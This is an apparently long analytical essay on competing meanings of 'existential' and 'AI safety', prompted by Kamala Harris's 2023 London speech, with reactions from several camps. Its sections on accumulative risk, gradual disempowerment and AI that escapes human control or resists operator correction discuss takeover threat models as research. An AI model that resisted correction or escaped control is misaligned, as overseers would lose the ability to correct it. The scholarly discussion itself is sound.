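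Harding and Kirk-Giannini think people should adopt a conception that explains why the field's typical research projects belong together and helps reduce the harm that AI causes. The Engineering Conception does badly on the first criterion because it leaves out work that isn't engineering, including Bostrom's arguments about what a superintelligent machine would want. The Catastrophic Conception leaves out bias, privacy and misinformation, so people who study these may have no say when governments ask for advice on AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophic ones should work together more closely, and that both should take part in political discussions.

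The Safety Conception is broad, but it does not cover everything, as its proponents point out. Much research on AI concerns who holds power and by what right, and its main purpose is not to reduce harm. Justice for people whom AI has already harmed also falls outside the conception. In the case of Harris's prisoner, AI safety would include preventing another false match but not compensating him for the first. Some members of the ethics camp may therefore find even this broad definition too narrow for their work.

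Their second purpose is more open to challenge, because whether a broad field reduces more harm than a narrow one depends on how people respond to the name. If funders read "AI safety" broadly and moved money from a large, neglected danger to smaller, familiar ones, the broad definition could make things worse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply, in effect, that people should judge each project on its merits. This is sound advice, but organizations often set up separate fields because they find that hard to do.

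Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reach a similar conclusion from the research literature. They closed their database search on 1 November 2023, the day of Harris's speech, so nothing they counted was a response to it. They also doubt that the usual split between near-term and long-term problems describes the work well. Research on whether a system resists deliberate attack, or accepts correction from its operators, matters for current systems and for much more powerful ones. This is a reason to have one field, and it doesn't depend on calling present harms existential.

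A broad definition of "AI safety" makes a narrow definition of "existential" more useful. Medicine covers both sprained ankles and cardiac arrest, and doctors would gain nothing by calling both "cardiac". Judging projects on their merits means comparing how many people a danger threatens, how badly and permanently it would harm them, and how likely it is. A field that includes both biased hiring software and human extinction needs words that distinguish them.

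Even people who want to reserve the word for humanity as a whole disagree about how narrow it should be. Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should mean primarily the risk of human extinction, since this is what most people in the AI debate are talking about. This would make the term easier to understand, but it would also de-emphasize outcomes in which humanity survives but loses its future for good, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Those are the existential catastrophes most similar to the ethics camp's fears about surveillance and concentrated power.

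## Can present harms add up to a catastrophe for humanity?

Millions of faulty decisions across many countries and institutions might threaten humanity, even though one cancelled health plan doesn't. If smaller harms could together permanently destroy civilization, some present harms would be existential in the strict sense, as parts of a larger danger. The ethics camp's examples could meet Bostrom's definition only in this way. Choosing a definition of "existential" can't settle whether this could happen, because that is a question of cause and effect.

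### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh gives the fullest account of this possibility. She keeps Ord's idea of the outcome, which is extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, and disputes only how it might come about. Under her *decisive* hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events could lead to this outcome, as in the standard example of the superintelligent paperclip maker. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, less severe disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much. Society may partly recover several times while becoming more fragile overall.

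Her method is systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. She describes four stages:

1. A disturbance starts somewhere, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. It spreads through connections, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.
3. The effects compound, because other systems build on the faulty output or because the disturbance feeds back on itself and grows.
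4. The whole system reaches a tipping point and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

In the decisive case, a single superintelligence causes the disturbance. It can reach almost everything, and each resource it acquires makes the next easier to get. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb a few institutions, and the disturbances amplify one another until society can no longer correct itself. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, the government adds more, and democratic institutions weaken with each round.

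Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart appliances and use networks of hijacked devices to attack infrastructure. Democracies spy on their citizens much as autocracies do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

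Civilization survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario makes it easier to see how separate harms could interact, but it is weak evidence that they would end civilization. Kasirzadeh says that a "modest perturbation" could trigger the collapse once society is fragile enough, but her scenario uses a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society. This makes it hard to tell how much the earlier harms contribute. Her insecurity threats also include private laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens, a danger the safety camp already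 feared. She gives little argument for why a terrible crisis would become one that humanity never recovers from. She does say that the hypothesis needs further testing, and recommends computer simulations.

She claims that the accumulative view can reconcile people who worry about social harms with people who worry about existential ones. She calls the usual separation between these concerns "epistemically unsound" because social harms may be an early stage of an existential catastrophe. One of her examples of this separation is Hinton's contrast between his concerns and Gebru's. She proposes a system that people from both camps could work on, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

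The reconciliation is only partial. She acknowledges in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications, and says she chose ones that could significantly affect whole systems. Her view therefore gives the safety camp a reason to care about mass surveillance, but not about a wrongful arrest that affects only the prisoner and his family.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and counts mass unemployment, concentrated power and the erosion of knowledge as accumulative. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction to argue that a model of AI risk by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne leaves out some ways a catastrophe could happen.

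*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies the accumulative hypothesis to employment. It argues that less widely shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI could increase polarization and are likely to cascade into "catastrophic transitions". It compares this to the industrial revolution, an awkward precedent because industrial societies went through great upheaval but eventually became much richer.

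One can also worry about accumulating harms without calling them existential. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) is about harm that builds up through repeated, everyday use of AI. It treats this as a different type of risk that deserves sustained attention "just as existential AI risks do".

### Risk factors

Ord connects smaller harms to the fate of humanity more cautiously. He calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or makes us less able to respond to one, even if it is not an existential risk itself. His main example is war between great powers. He estimates the size of a risk factor by asking how much the total existential risk would fall without it.

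Toby Ord guesses in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that ruling out great-power war would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. He puts the total risk at one in six, so war's share is about one in 60. That is far more than the risk from asteroids, although people who worry about extinction tend to see work on asteroids as closer to their cause than work on world peace. The shares of different factors don't have to add up to the total, because they overlap. In an interview with Fitch, Ord suggests that mass unemployment caused by AI could also be a risk factor, since it might push distressed countries toward dangerous new ideologies.

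More than a year before Harris's speech, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied this idea to AI that already existed. They argue, for example, that social media algorithms favor content that provokes anger, which increases polarization and spreads disinformation. Polarized legislatures then find it harder to pass laws on pressing dangers. In a pandemic, people who distrust the authorities may refuse to quarantine or get vaccinated, which could matter a great deal if the pathogen is much deadlier than the COVID-19 virus.

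These causal chains are plausible, and they don't depend on machines becoming smarter than people. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much any of them adds to existential risk. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, such as help responding to a pandemic, so their work can't show whether existing AI makes humanity less safe overall.

A risk factor makes some other catastrophe more likely or harder to survive, whereas under the accumulative hypothesis the harms themselves make up most of the catastrophe. The two are hard to separate in practice because Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also requires a triggering event. "Risk factor" is usually the better description of a present harm, since one can then say that disinformation endangers humanity without showing that it could end civilization.

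### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither a trigger nor a collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests, however imperfectly, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't function without people. Pay for human labor makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. States depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and run the administration, so even autocrats have to keep some of them content.

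If AI can do almost all of this work more cheaply, companies and governments will have less reason to look after people. Those that keep humans in charge will lose out to competitors that don't. Companies that profit from replacing people can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

Some remedies could make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the state for money, while the state no longer needs their taxes.

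In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little influence over where society is going. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think even the relative kind would be an enormous loss of human potential. They argue that it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently lost its influence, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

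A gradual catastrophe fits Bostrom's original definition better than Ord's, because Ord requires a decisive event. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, Bostrom's 2002 paper included a scenario in which evolutionary development slowly erodes our potential or our core values. The strict sense of "existential" has therefore included gradual catastrophes from the beginning.

Lost work is the present harm most clearly connected to this argument, but the argument is mostly about future AI that can replace people in nearly every role. A translator who loses her job to current software has suffered a present harm, but her case is at most early evidence that the process has begun.

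*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, also distinguishes harm to individuals from harm to humanity. It uses the term "situational disempowerment" for cases where a user comes away from a conversation with a distorted view of reality or a value judgment that isn't really his own. It describes the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* as "more permanent, structural, and pervasive". The study suggests that situational disempowerment could lead to this broader process if people who work with AI outcompete people who work alone, while producing results that reflect human values less well.

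### Harris's examples as parts of a larger danger

Of Harris's four examples, disinformation is the most plausible contributor to existential risk. To show that it contributes, a researcher would need evidence that AI-generated falsehoods change what people believe or whom they trust, that governments function worse as a result, and that this makes an unrecoverable disaster more likely. Harris asked whether misinformation is existential "for democracy", which requires only the first two steps, provided the damage to government is severe enough. It doesn't require the third because humanity could still recover if democracy ended in many countries.

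The case of the man who loses his health plan fails Ord's test, because the danger to humanity would be the same if he had kept it. Ending all wrongful refusals of care by algorithms might reduce the danger slightly, since refusals on that scale could lead people to believe that no institution will listen to them. But that claim is about how a pattern of refusals affects institutions, and it would need its own evidence.

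A right of appeal might not protect those institutions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical future in which people can formally challenge automated decisions, but the auditors are themselves AI systems and challenges almost never succeed. The procedure makes institutions look accountable, so they can hand over more decisions to AI. The paper calls this "legitimacy laundering".

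The other two examples matter to humanity's future for different reasons than they matter to the victims. Deepfakes may threaten democracy partly through what Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, like other researchers, call the "liar's dividend". Once people know convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. That threat has little to do with the harm a partner's threats cause the woman in Harris's speech.

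Facial recognition harmed the father in Harris's speech because it made a mistake. But the technology could contribute to an existential catastrophe by working well, if it helped a repressive world government stay in power permanently. Making it more accurate would prevent some wrongful arrests but could also make such a government more effective. Anyone who treats the two dangers as one might miss this conflict.

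So "existential for him" and "contributes to existential risk" are different claims, and either can be true without the other. Whether losing a health plan is existential for the patient depends on his circumstances, while whether the algorithm contributes to existential risk depends on how it affects institutions and how those effects change the chance of a catastrophe. A faulty algorithm might kill a patient without making humanity less safe, and a social media algorithm might add to existential risk by making a hundred million people slightly more suspicious of their neighbors, without ruining anyone's life.

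### Thresholds and recovery

Nobody has said how much harm would add up to a catastrophe, which is an obvious difficulty for the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh suggests ways to set a threshold, including historical evidence, expert judgment and continuous monitoring, but leaves the task to future work. Kulveit and colleagues also list tipping points among the open questions.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* goes a little further by proposing a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding lost human expertise would cost more than institutions could justify. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how much institutions have delegated to it, and how widely human abilities have declined. The paper identifies what researchers should look for, but not where the threshold would be for any major system.

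A threshold may exist even if nobody knows where it lies, and waiting to find out could be disastrous. But without even a rough estimate of its location, it is hard to say whether a particular harm brings society closer to collapse. Supporters of the hypothesis could interpret any bad year as confirmation and any good year as a temporary recovery.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies and everyday life largely recovered.

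*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) offers the most detailed criticism of both gradual scenarios. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that they show society sliding toward disaster without serious opposition, and that they include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would limit it. People have resisted disruptive technologies before, from the Luddites who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who won limits on AI in 2023. The European Union, which protects workers more strongly, might also absorb job losses better than the United States, so he thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

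This criticism is a little unfair to both works. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes a society that gradually loses its ability to correct itself, which implies it had that ability to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They conclude that people might fail, because governments could use AI to predict and suppress protest, and countries that gave up AI's economic benefits could lose power to those that didn't. International competition might therefore spread disempowerment, whereas Jedlička expects differences between countries to interrupt it.

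Resistance does not guarantee a good outcome either. Jedlička expects conflict that could turn violent, and says that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases people survived. Societies have often corrected themselves, but they have never had to do so alongside machines that think better than people do. If he is right, a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely, but he accepts that some paths could still end there.

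### Does almost any harm qualify?

If a harm counts because it weakens society, many things count. Better education, for example, probably makes humanity a little safer. Ord saw this problem in his own idea, which he called "a dangerous observation" when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He worried that people who cared about existential risk would use it to justify ordinary good works that already had plenty of support, and would neglect specific dangers that few people were working on. His answer was to compare how much each harm adds to existential risk, since almost everything adds something.

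Ord was also skeptical of scenarios that need several things to go wrong together. Two independent events that each have a 1-in-100 chance of happening have only a 1-in-10,000 chance of both happening. The MISTER scenario combines five kinds of trouble. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 1-in-5 chance of becoming severe. The chance of all five becoming severe would be 1 in 3,125 if they were independent, but 1 in 5 if they always occurred together. Kasirzadeh argues that they would make one another worse. That is a reasonable answer to Ord, but the probability then depends almost entirely on the strength of the connections, which her thought experiment describes but doesn't measure.

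Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, suggested that a story about a long chain of disasters may be persuasive simply because its details make it vivid. Each added event can make the story seem more likely, although it can only make the whole story less likely. The same caution applies to detailed stories about a superintelligence that takes over the world.

### Limiting the term to extinction

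Even someone who accepted all of this reasoning might not want to call the result an existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues, who would use the term primarily for human extinction, name two main ways AI might cause it: accidents or misuse, such as an engineered disease, and machines that pursue goals contrary to human interests. They do not list a slow accumulation of social harms.

Under their definition, the MISTER scenario would count only if the collapse eventually killed everyone, and Kasirzadeh doesn't say it would. Relative disempowerment wouldn't count, because people would still be alive and possibly rich. Absolute disempowerment might count, since Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly lead to extinction. The narrower term would thus exclude most of the outcomes that could make present harms existential in the strict sense.

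*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a range of outcomes. It discusses literal extinction separately from the collapse of civilization and argues that extinction needs its own analysis. Researchers who follow this approach can keep the broader term without causing confusion, provided they say which outcome they mean and give evidence for that one.

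## How the safety and ethics camps responded

The people who praised Harris's speech in November 2023 repeated her examples but not the word "existential". Objections to the word came mostly in the summer of 2024, after she became a presidential candidate and people who feared extinction from AI had to decide whether to help elect her. Journalists, officials and political opponents, who belonged to neither camp, also said a lot in the first few days, much of it about whether she had upstaged Rishi Sunak.

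### Praise from Congress and civil society

Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Ed Markey had asked Harris on 31 October to promote an inclusive definition of AI safety, and they welcomed her speech the next day. In a joint statement, they called her adoption of such a definition, together with her commitment to civil and privacy rights, "a significant step in the right direction" (*Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London, Congresswoman Jacobs*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2023). They also said that Congress had to pass comprehensive AI laws, with an emphasis on privacy, fairness and transparency.

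Jacobs and Markey mentioned "societal harms" affecting people across the country but did not call them existential. In their letter of the day before, they had applauded the British government for including a roundtable on societal risks at the Bletchley summit (Markey and Jacobs, 2023), so they did not treat the summit as a meeting about extinction alone.

On 10 November, the Tech Oversight Project (2023), an American group that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, organized and published a longer thank-you letter with 19 signatories, including itself. The others included the digital rights groups Access Now and Public Knowledge, the consumer group Public Citizen, the country's two big teachers' unions and Encode Justice, a youth organization concerned with AI. The signatories commended Harris for "shifting public attention to these immediate harms" and said that policymakers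 needed to hear such stories to prevent similar harms.

The signatories did not use the word "existential" in their letter. They quoted Harris's descriptions of the senior, the threatened woman and the imprisoned father, but ended each quotation just before she asked whether the harm was existential. They also quoted the New York Times report on the speech, choosing a line about how AI could "disenfranchise and discriminate against vulnerable populations" over the headline about existential harm.

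The letter made a more definite claim about democracy than Harris had. She had asked whether a flood of misinformation was not existential for democracy, while the signatories wrote that AI "is already undermining democracy". Their two recent examples were deepfake videos in Slovakia, which they said people had used to sway voters, and a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition in Britain. Both examples show that people were using AI to deceive voters, but they don't show that democracy was weaker as a result.

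In the announcement that accompanied the letter, the Tech Oversight Project thanked Harris for tackling the harms of today "over industry-led talking points" that obscured what people were already going through. This is a version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and it also suggests that companies encourage such talk. But Harris had not mentioned industry talking points in her remarks on existential threats, and the group credited her with putting present harms first, which she had not done.

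The letter itself was more cautious. Its signatories wrote that the harms of AI "are not only hypothetical", which allows for future dangers too. They also welcomed the new AI Safety Institute, whose job included testing models for dangerous capabilities.

None of these supporters objected to Harris's borrowing the word, but that is weak evidence that they approved of it, since people are unlikely to criticize vocabulary in a letter of thanks. Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini had themselves used the word, or its abbreviation, for present harms, while Emily Bender and Alex Hanna had preferred to contrast such harms with existential risk. The signatories did neither, and instead described what had happened to people and asked for laws.

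### Readings from outside the two camps

Politico treated the speech as a contest between governments. Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt opened their article of 1 November by saying that Harris had shown Sunak who was boss. They described her emphasis on the "full spectrum" of risks as "a gentle rebuke to Sunak's summit", which they said had a "laser focus on the unrealized existential risks" of AI. The full article survives in the Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off* (2024).

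White House officials did not discourage this reading. One told the reporters, "You're picking up what we're putting down", and others made clear that Harris had deliberately included present harms. They also said she had been pressing colleagues since June to finish the executive order, because she did not like to travel empty-handed. The officials seem to have wanted other countries, including Britain, to copy the American approach. Persuading those countries to use "existential" more broadly was at most a small part of that aim.

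Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, answered that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown". He said companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones, so the dangers of advanced AI were near-term too. He may well have been right about the timing, but his answer didn't address the critics' complaint, which was about the harms the summit covered. Discrimination by an existing system is a different harm from loss of control over a new one, even if both are near-term.

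Sunak welcomed the speech rather than treating it as a rebuke. The transcript of their Downing Street meeting, *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister* (Harris, 2023), records him praising her speech and calling her a leader on AI. He told a Politico podcast that he was "really pleased" she had given it while he was hosting the summit, and denied that Washington had upstaged him. He was welcoming an important guest on camera, though, and he did not say which part of the speech he had found significant.

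Michael Frank described the dispute more calmly in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He thought Harris had "channeled" a criticism already common in civil society, that concentrating on the most advanced models undermined work on bias, discrimination and dehumanized automation. He cited her question about the senior and his healthcare plan as an example. He thought she had "arguably" put the case more diplomatically than other skeptics, some of whom accused powerful companies of taking over the idea of AI safety.

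Frank also reported that most of the civil society groups in town for the summit had met separately at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley Park. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle* (Harris, 2023), by contrast, Harris emphasized civil society's inclusion. When a reporter asked her on 2 November whether other leaders now better understood the full spectrum of risks, she answered that the American voice had been significant and that her government had made it a priority for civil society to have "an equal voice at the table". Some groups did take part in the summit, but those at the British Library could reasonably have disputed that civil society's voice was equal.

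Frank's summary of the discussions also makes Politico's phrase "laser focus" look exaggerated. Delegates discussed discrimination, job losses and concentrated economic power as well as misuse and rogue AI. They concluded that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and "do not present an existential risk".

In *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, published on 2 November in the conservative British magazine The Spectator, Angus Colwell called the speech "impressively rubbish" and complained of 14 minutes of waffle. He argued that insurers already drop elderly people by mistake, courts already jail the innocent, and disinformation is ancient. AI is supposed to compensate for human error, he wrote, while Harris seemed to think it would "create errors out of nothing".

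Colwell was right that the harms in Harris's examples are older than AI, and an accurate algorithm might wrongly remove fewer people from their health plans than human clerks do. That depends on error rates, which neither he nor Harris discussed. But her example was a *faulty* algorithm, which can repeat the same mistake in every file it handles. The patient's loss is just as bad if a clerk caused it, so Colwell's point affects how much to blame AI but not whether the loss is existential.

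He used "existential" in the strict sense himself, calling AI perhaps "the gravest existential threat", and he thought Harris had turned away from that danger to the civil rights language she was comfortable with. He wrote that sometimes the issue really is that the technology "might kill all of us". He did not speak for the safety camp, but some of its members made much the same complaint nine months later.

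Colwell also predicted that AI would become a partisan subject. He put Elon Musk, Dominic Cummings and a technology-minded right on one side, believing that AI could kill everyone. On the other he put people like Harris and Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who had joined Meta, who supposedly thought such talk covered up the problem of bias. The prediction did not hold up in the United States. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI as a hindrance to innovation, and the next administration dropped bias from the AI Safety Institute's work without taking up extinction in its place.

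American Republicans also mocked the speech, but they said less about AI. According to the Washington Examiner, the Republican National Committee shared a clip in which Harris asked whether misinformation was not existential for democracy and then said that AI could help fight the climate crisis. Its caption quoted only the climate remark. The newspaper also mentioned her poor approval ratings, 36% in one September poll, and asked whether the trip would improve them.

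### The safety camp and the Bletchley Declaration

The wording of the Bletchley Declaration also worried safety writers that week. The declaration, which the United States, China and the other countries at the summit signed on its first day, recognized that the most advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm, but it did not mention existential risk or extinction. In *On the UK Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI blogger who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, wrote, "Catastrophic is not as good as existential or extinction but will have to do."

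He was pleased with the summit overall and said such progress would have thrilled him six months earlier. But he found it "deeply disappointing" that Sunak, who had spoken plainly about existential risk before, conspicuously avoided the subject in his closing speech, presumably to keep everyone in agreement. Control AI, which campaigns about extinction, criticized both omissions more harshly.

Harris had been more explicit than the declaration. She spoke of dangers to humanity's very existence, which is close to what Mowshowitz wanted governments to say. But to a safety campaigner, her use of "existential" for present harms could seem to take that acknowledgment back.

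Mowshowitz rejected the idea that people must choose between addressing present and future dangers, calling the supposed trade-off "itself a distraction from doing good things". He and Harris agreed on this, since she also wanted governments to deal with both. They disagreed about whether to reserve the word "existential" for the larger danger, and the safety camp said more about that once she was running for president.

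### Harris as a candidate, July and August 2024

After President Biden withdrew from the election on 21 July 2024, reporters began looking for Harris's views on AI, and the London speech was the obvious source. Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, told advocates of regulation in *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* that her candidacy was "probably a good thing". It reported that she took the potential risks seriously, citing her words about the existence of humanity and her concern about bioweapons and cyberattacks.

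Transformer also described Harris as interested in broadening the definition of AI safety, which it treated as an addition to her concern about catastrophe. The article left out her four questions, so its readers did not learn that she had used "existential" in a second way. Besides the speech, it relied on her demand for legislation, her remark that voluntary commitments were not enough, and her statement that AI companies had a legal and moral responsibility to make their products safe. GZERO Media (2024), which covers international politics, likewise reported on 23 July that she had spoken about both existential risks and present harms such as deepfakes and wrongful convictions.

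Some effective altruists thought this was far too generous. *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election* (alexlintz, 2024), posted on 21 August, urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to give time and money to the campaign. The post said that many of the team behind it had temporarily left work on AI safety and governance to do this. It originally said that Harris had mentioned being concerned about existential risk and had so far emphasized present harms more, without dismissing longer-term ones.

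One commenter objected that the author was seeing what he wanted to see. The commenter argued that Harris had come to Britain for a summit on the largest dangers and could hardly ignore them without snubbing an ally, so she mentioned them once and then derailed the conversation with "non-sequiturs" about insurance, deepfakes and facial recognition. In the commenter's view, nobody who feared the death of everyone on Earth would compare it with one person's insurance problem. The commenter cited Politico's "rebuke" as evidence that others had read the speech the same way, and concluded that Harris was basically rejecting AI safety.

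The commenter was right that Harris's phrase about existential threats is poor evidence of what she believed. She described how people "often" referred to those threats, gave two examples of misuse and moved on within a few sentences. Most of the policies she announced concerned other things. The commenter thought Donald Trump might be closer to the safety camp's concerns, because he had explained, without a teleprompter, how a deepfake might start a war.

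The charge that Harris rejected AI safety goes too far, since threats to humanity came first in her definition of it. She never said that a cancelled health plan was the same as extinction, or as bad. Her examples are non-sequiturs only if the speech was about existential risk in the strict sense. She had announced a speech about AI in general, at an embassy rather than at the summit, so other harms were relevant, though it was odd to call them existential.

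Transformer and the commenter drew opposite conclusions from the same few lines because they applied different tests. For Transformer, it was enough that a likely nominee had publicly acknowledged the danger and wanted laws, though a politician can do that by reading out a sentence written by an aide. The commenter looked for signs of sincere fear, such as raising the subject unprompted, and found none, but almost every politician would fail that test.

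The post's author accepted the criticism that the quotations did not show Harris was personally concerned about existential risk, and said that people knew little about her views on catastrophic dangers. He rewrote his summary to say that she "tends to focus on present harms, but has expressed some concern about existential risk". He added that, by speaking of harms that feel existential to individuals, she had implicitly given global threats lower priority. He also expanded the account of what Trump had said about AI.

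The revision improved the post, but it still relies heavily on the word "implicitly", because a person can add threats to a list without ranking the first one lower. In Seoul in October 2026, Harris warned of systems that escape human control. That speech is better evidence that she takes the larger danger seriously, but it came two years after the election.

Others in the same community doubted that her personal beliefs mattered much. One defender suspected that Harris did not deeply believe AI was an existential risk, but preferred her anyway because politicians have to balance many demands and her administration's record on AI was good. The administration had set up an AI Safety Institute and obtained safety commitments from companies, and Republicans had promised to repeal its executive order. The defender also thought that a politician who wanted to regulate biased algorithms might be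 somewhat more willing to regulate dangerous ones.

A second discussion that year covered similar points more briefly. One participant said that Harris had shown, at best, ignorance of what "existential" means. Another thought that even someone who took extinction seriously might find it easier to build support for regulation by talking about existing problems. A third liked the phrases "full spectrum" and "additional threats" because neither dismissed the risk to humanity, but admitted that interpreting her wording this way was somewhat speculative.

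Later in the campaign, *Why the 2024 election matters, the AI risk case for Harris* estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2032 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrived before then. It put the chance at 30% if Harris won and 35% if Trump did. On those estimates, a Harris victory would make the risk one-seventh lower than a Trump victory would.

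One reader found the figures "very shaky" and said the order could easily be the reverse. Others asked how much of the gap came from the candidates' AI policies rather than their competence and respect for democracy, and whether AI companies would lobby a Harris administration to drop safety rules. These are sensible questions, and a candidate's vocabulary has little bearing on them. Her use of "existential" was at most an irritation to a supporter who began from such an estimate.

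On 22 July the Tech Oversight Project, a civil society group, reissued Politico's article in Harris's honor. Its director, Sacha Haworth, called Harris "a champion for AI safety" and praised her for protecting Americans from harm AI was already causing. Haworth used "AI safety" in the broad sense Harris had proposed, as the letter's signatories had in November. This was the term from the speech that Harris's admirers took up, and some people in the safety camp were already convinced it had lost its meaning.

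### "Notkilleveryoneism"

Researchers who worked on extinction risk were complaining about the use of "AI safety" before Harris's speech. They had used the phrase as the name of their field, but other people used it for offensive chatbots, biased software and ordinary reliability. Some of the researchers began saying "AI notkilleveryoneism" because it was hard to misunderstand. In March 2023 the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2023), one of the oldest groups working on the danger from superintelligent AI, published a post about a neglected type of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The post included "alignment" in brackets to explain the new term, which the author apparently used because "alignment" was no longer specific enough.

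"Alignment" had itself replaced an earlier term, "AI safety". *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a newsletter essay by an AI researcher, quotes the writer's 2021 doctoral thesis. The thesis said that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on reducing existential risk from AI, but that "AI alignment" was becoming more popular because it was more specific. The associations of the two terms then reversed. A researcher recently told the writer, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and the writer thought the same person might have said the opposite five years before.

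These terms follow a fairly clear pattern. A group picks a word for a danger that few people take seriously, the word gains respect and funding, others use it for their own work, and the group looks for a narrower word. Some members of the safety camp expected people to stretch "catastrophic risk" in the same way, until it covered accidents that killed a few dozen people, and thought "existential risk" would be harder to stretch. Harris applied "existential" to present harms in four questions, which suggests that the term wasn't much harder to stretch.

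"Notkilleveryoneism" would be harder than most words to stretch to present harms, since nobody could sensibly ask whether a cancelled health plan kills everyone. But it is useless in a government report, and it covers less than Bostrom's definition, which includes a permanent global tyranny that kills only some people. It also commits its users to a strong prediction. People who think a rogue AI might seize power and leave many humans alive have asked others in the safety camp not to talk about killing literally everyone unless they expect that.

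Some safety researchers resent the ethics camp's claim on the term "AI safety". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compared the way people now talk about safe AI with safety science, the discipline behind industrial standards for electronics and cars. In safety science, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Assessors traditionally looked for direct and mostly physical damage, such as burns, broken bones or ruined equipment.

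Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has since spread outward to new kinds of harm and downward to milder ones, the two movements Nick Haslam described in psychology. Their main examples of the outward movement are systemic injustice and existential risk. To a safety engineer in the car industry, then, both the ethics camp and the safety camp came late to the word and broadened its meaning. Fearnley and Habli think the main cause was the technology, because systems that learn, converse and operate across many sectors can do kinds of harm that a railway signal could not.

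They do not say whether the change was good or bad overall. A wider concept can draw attention to overlooked suffering, but it can also make the worst cases seem ordinary. Their argument does weaken any claim to own a term, though. If prior use decided ownership, "safety" would belong to the engineers and not to either camp.

### Two research communities, seldom working together

The strongest evidence about the distance between the camps comes from a study of who writes papers with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, December 2025) began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on AI, language processing, ethics and security between 2020 and 2025. It selected papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard those that were not about either subject. That left 6,442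 papers by 20,690 people.

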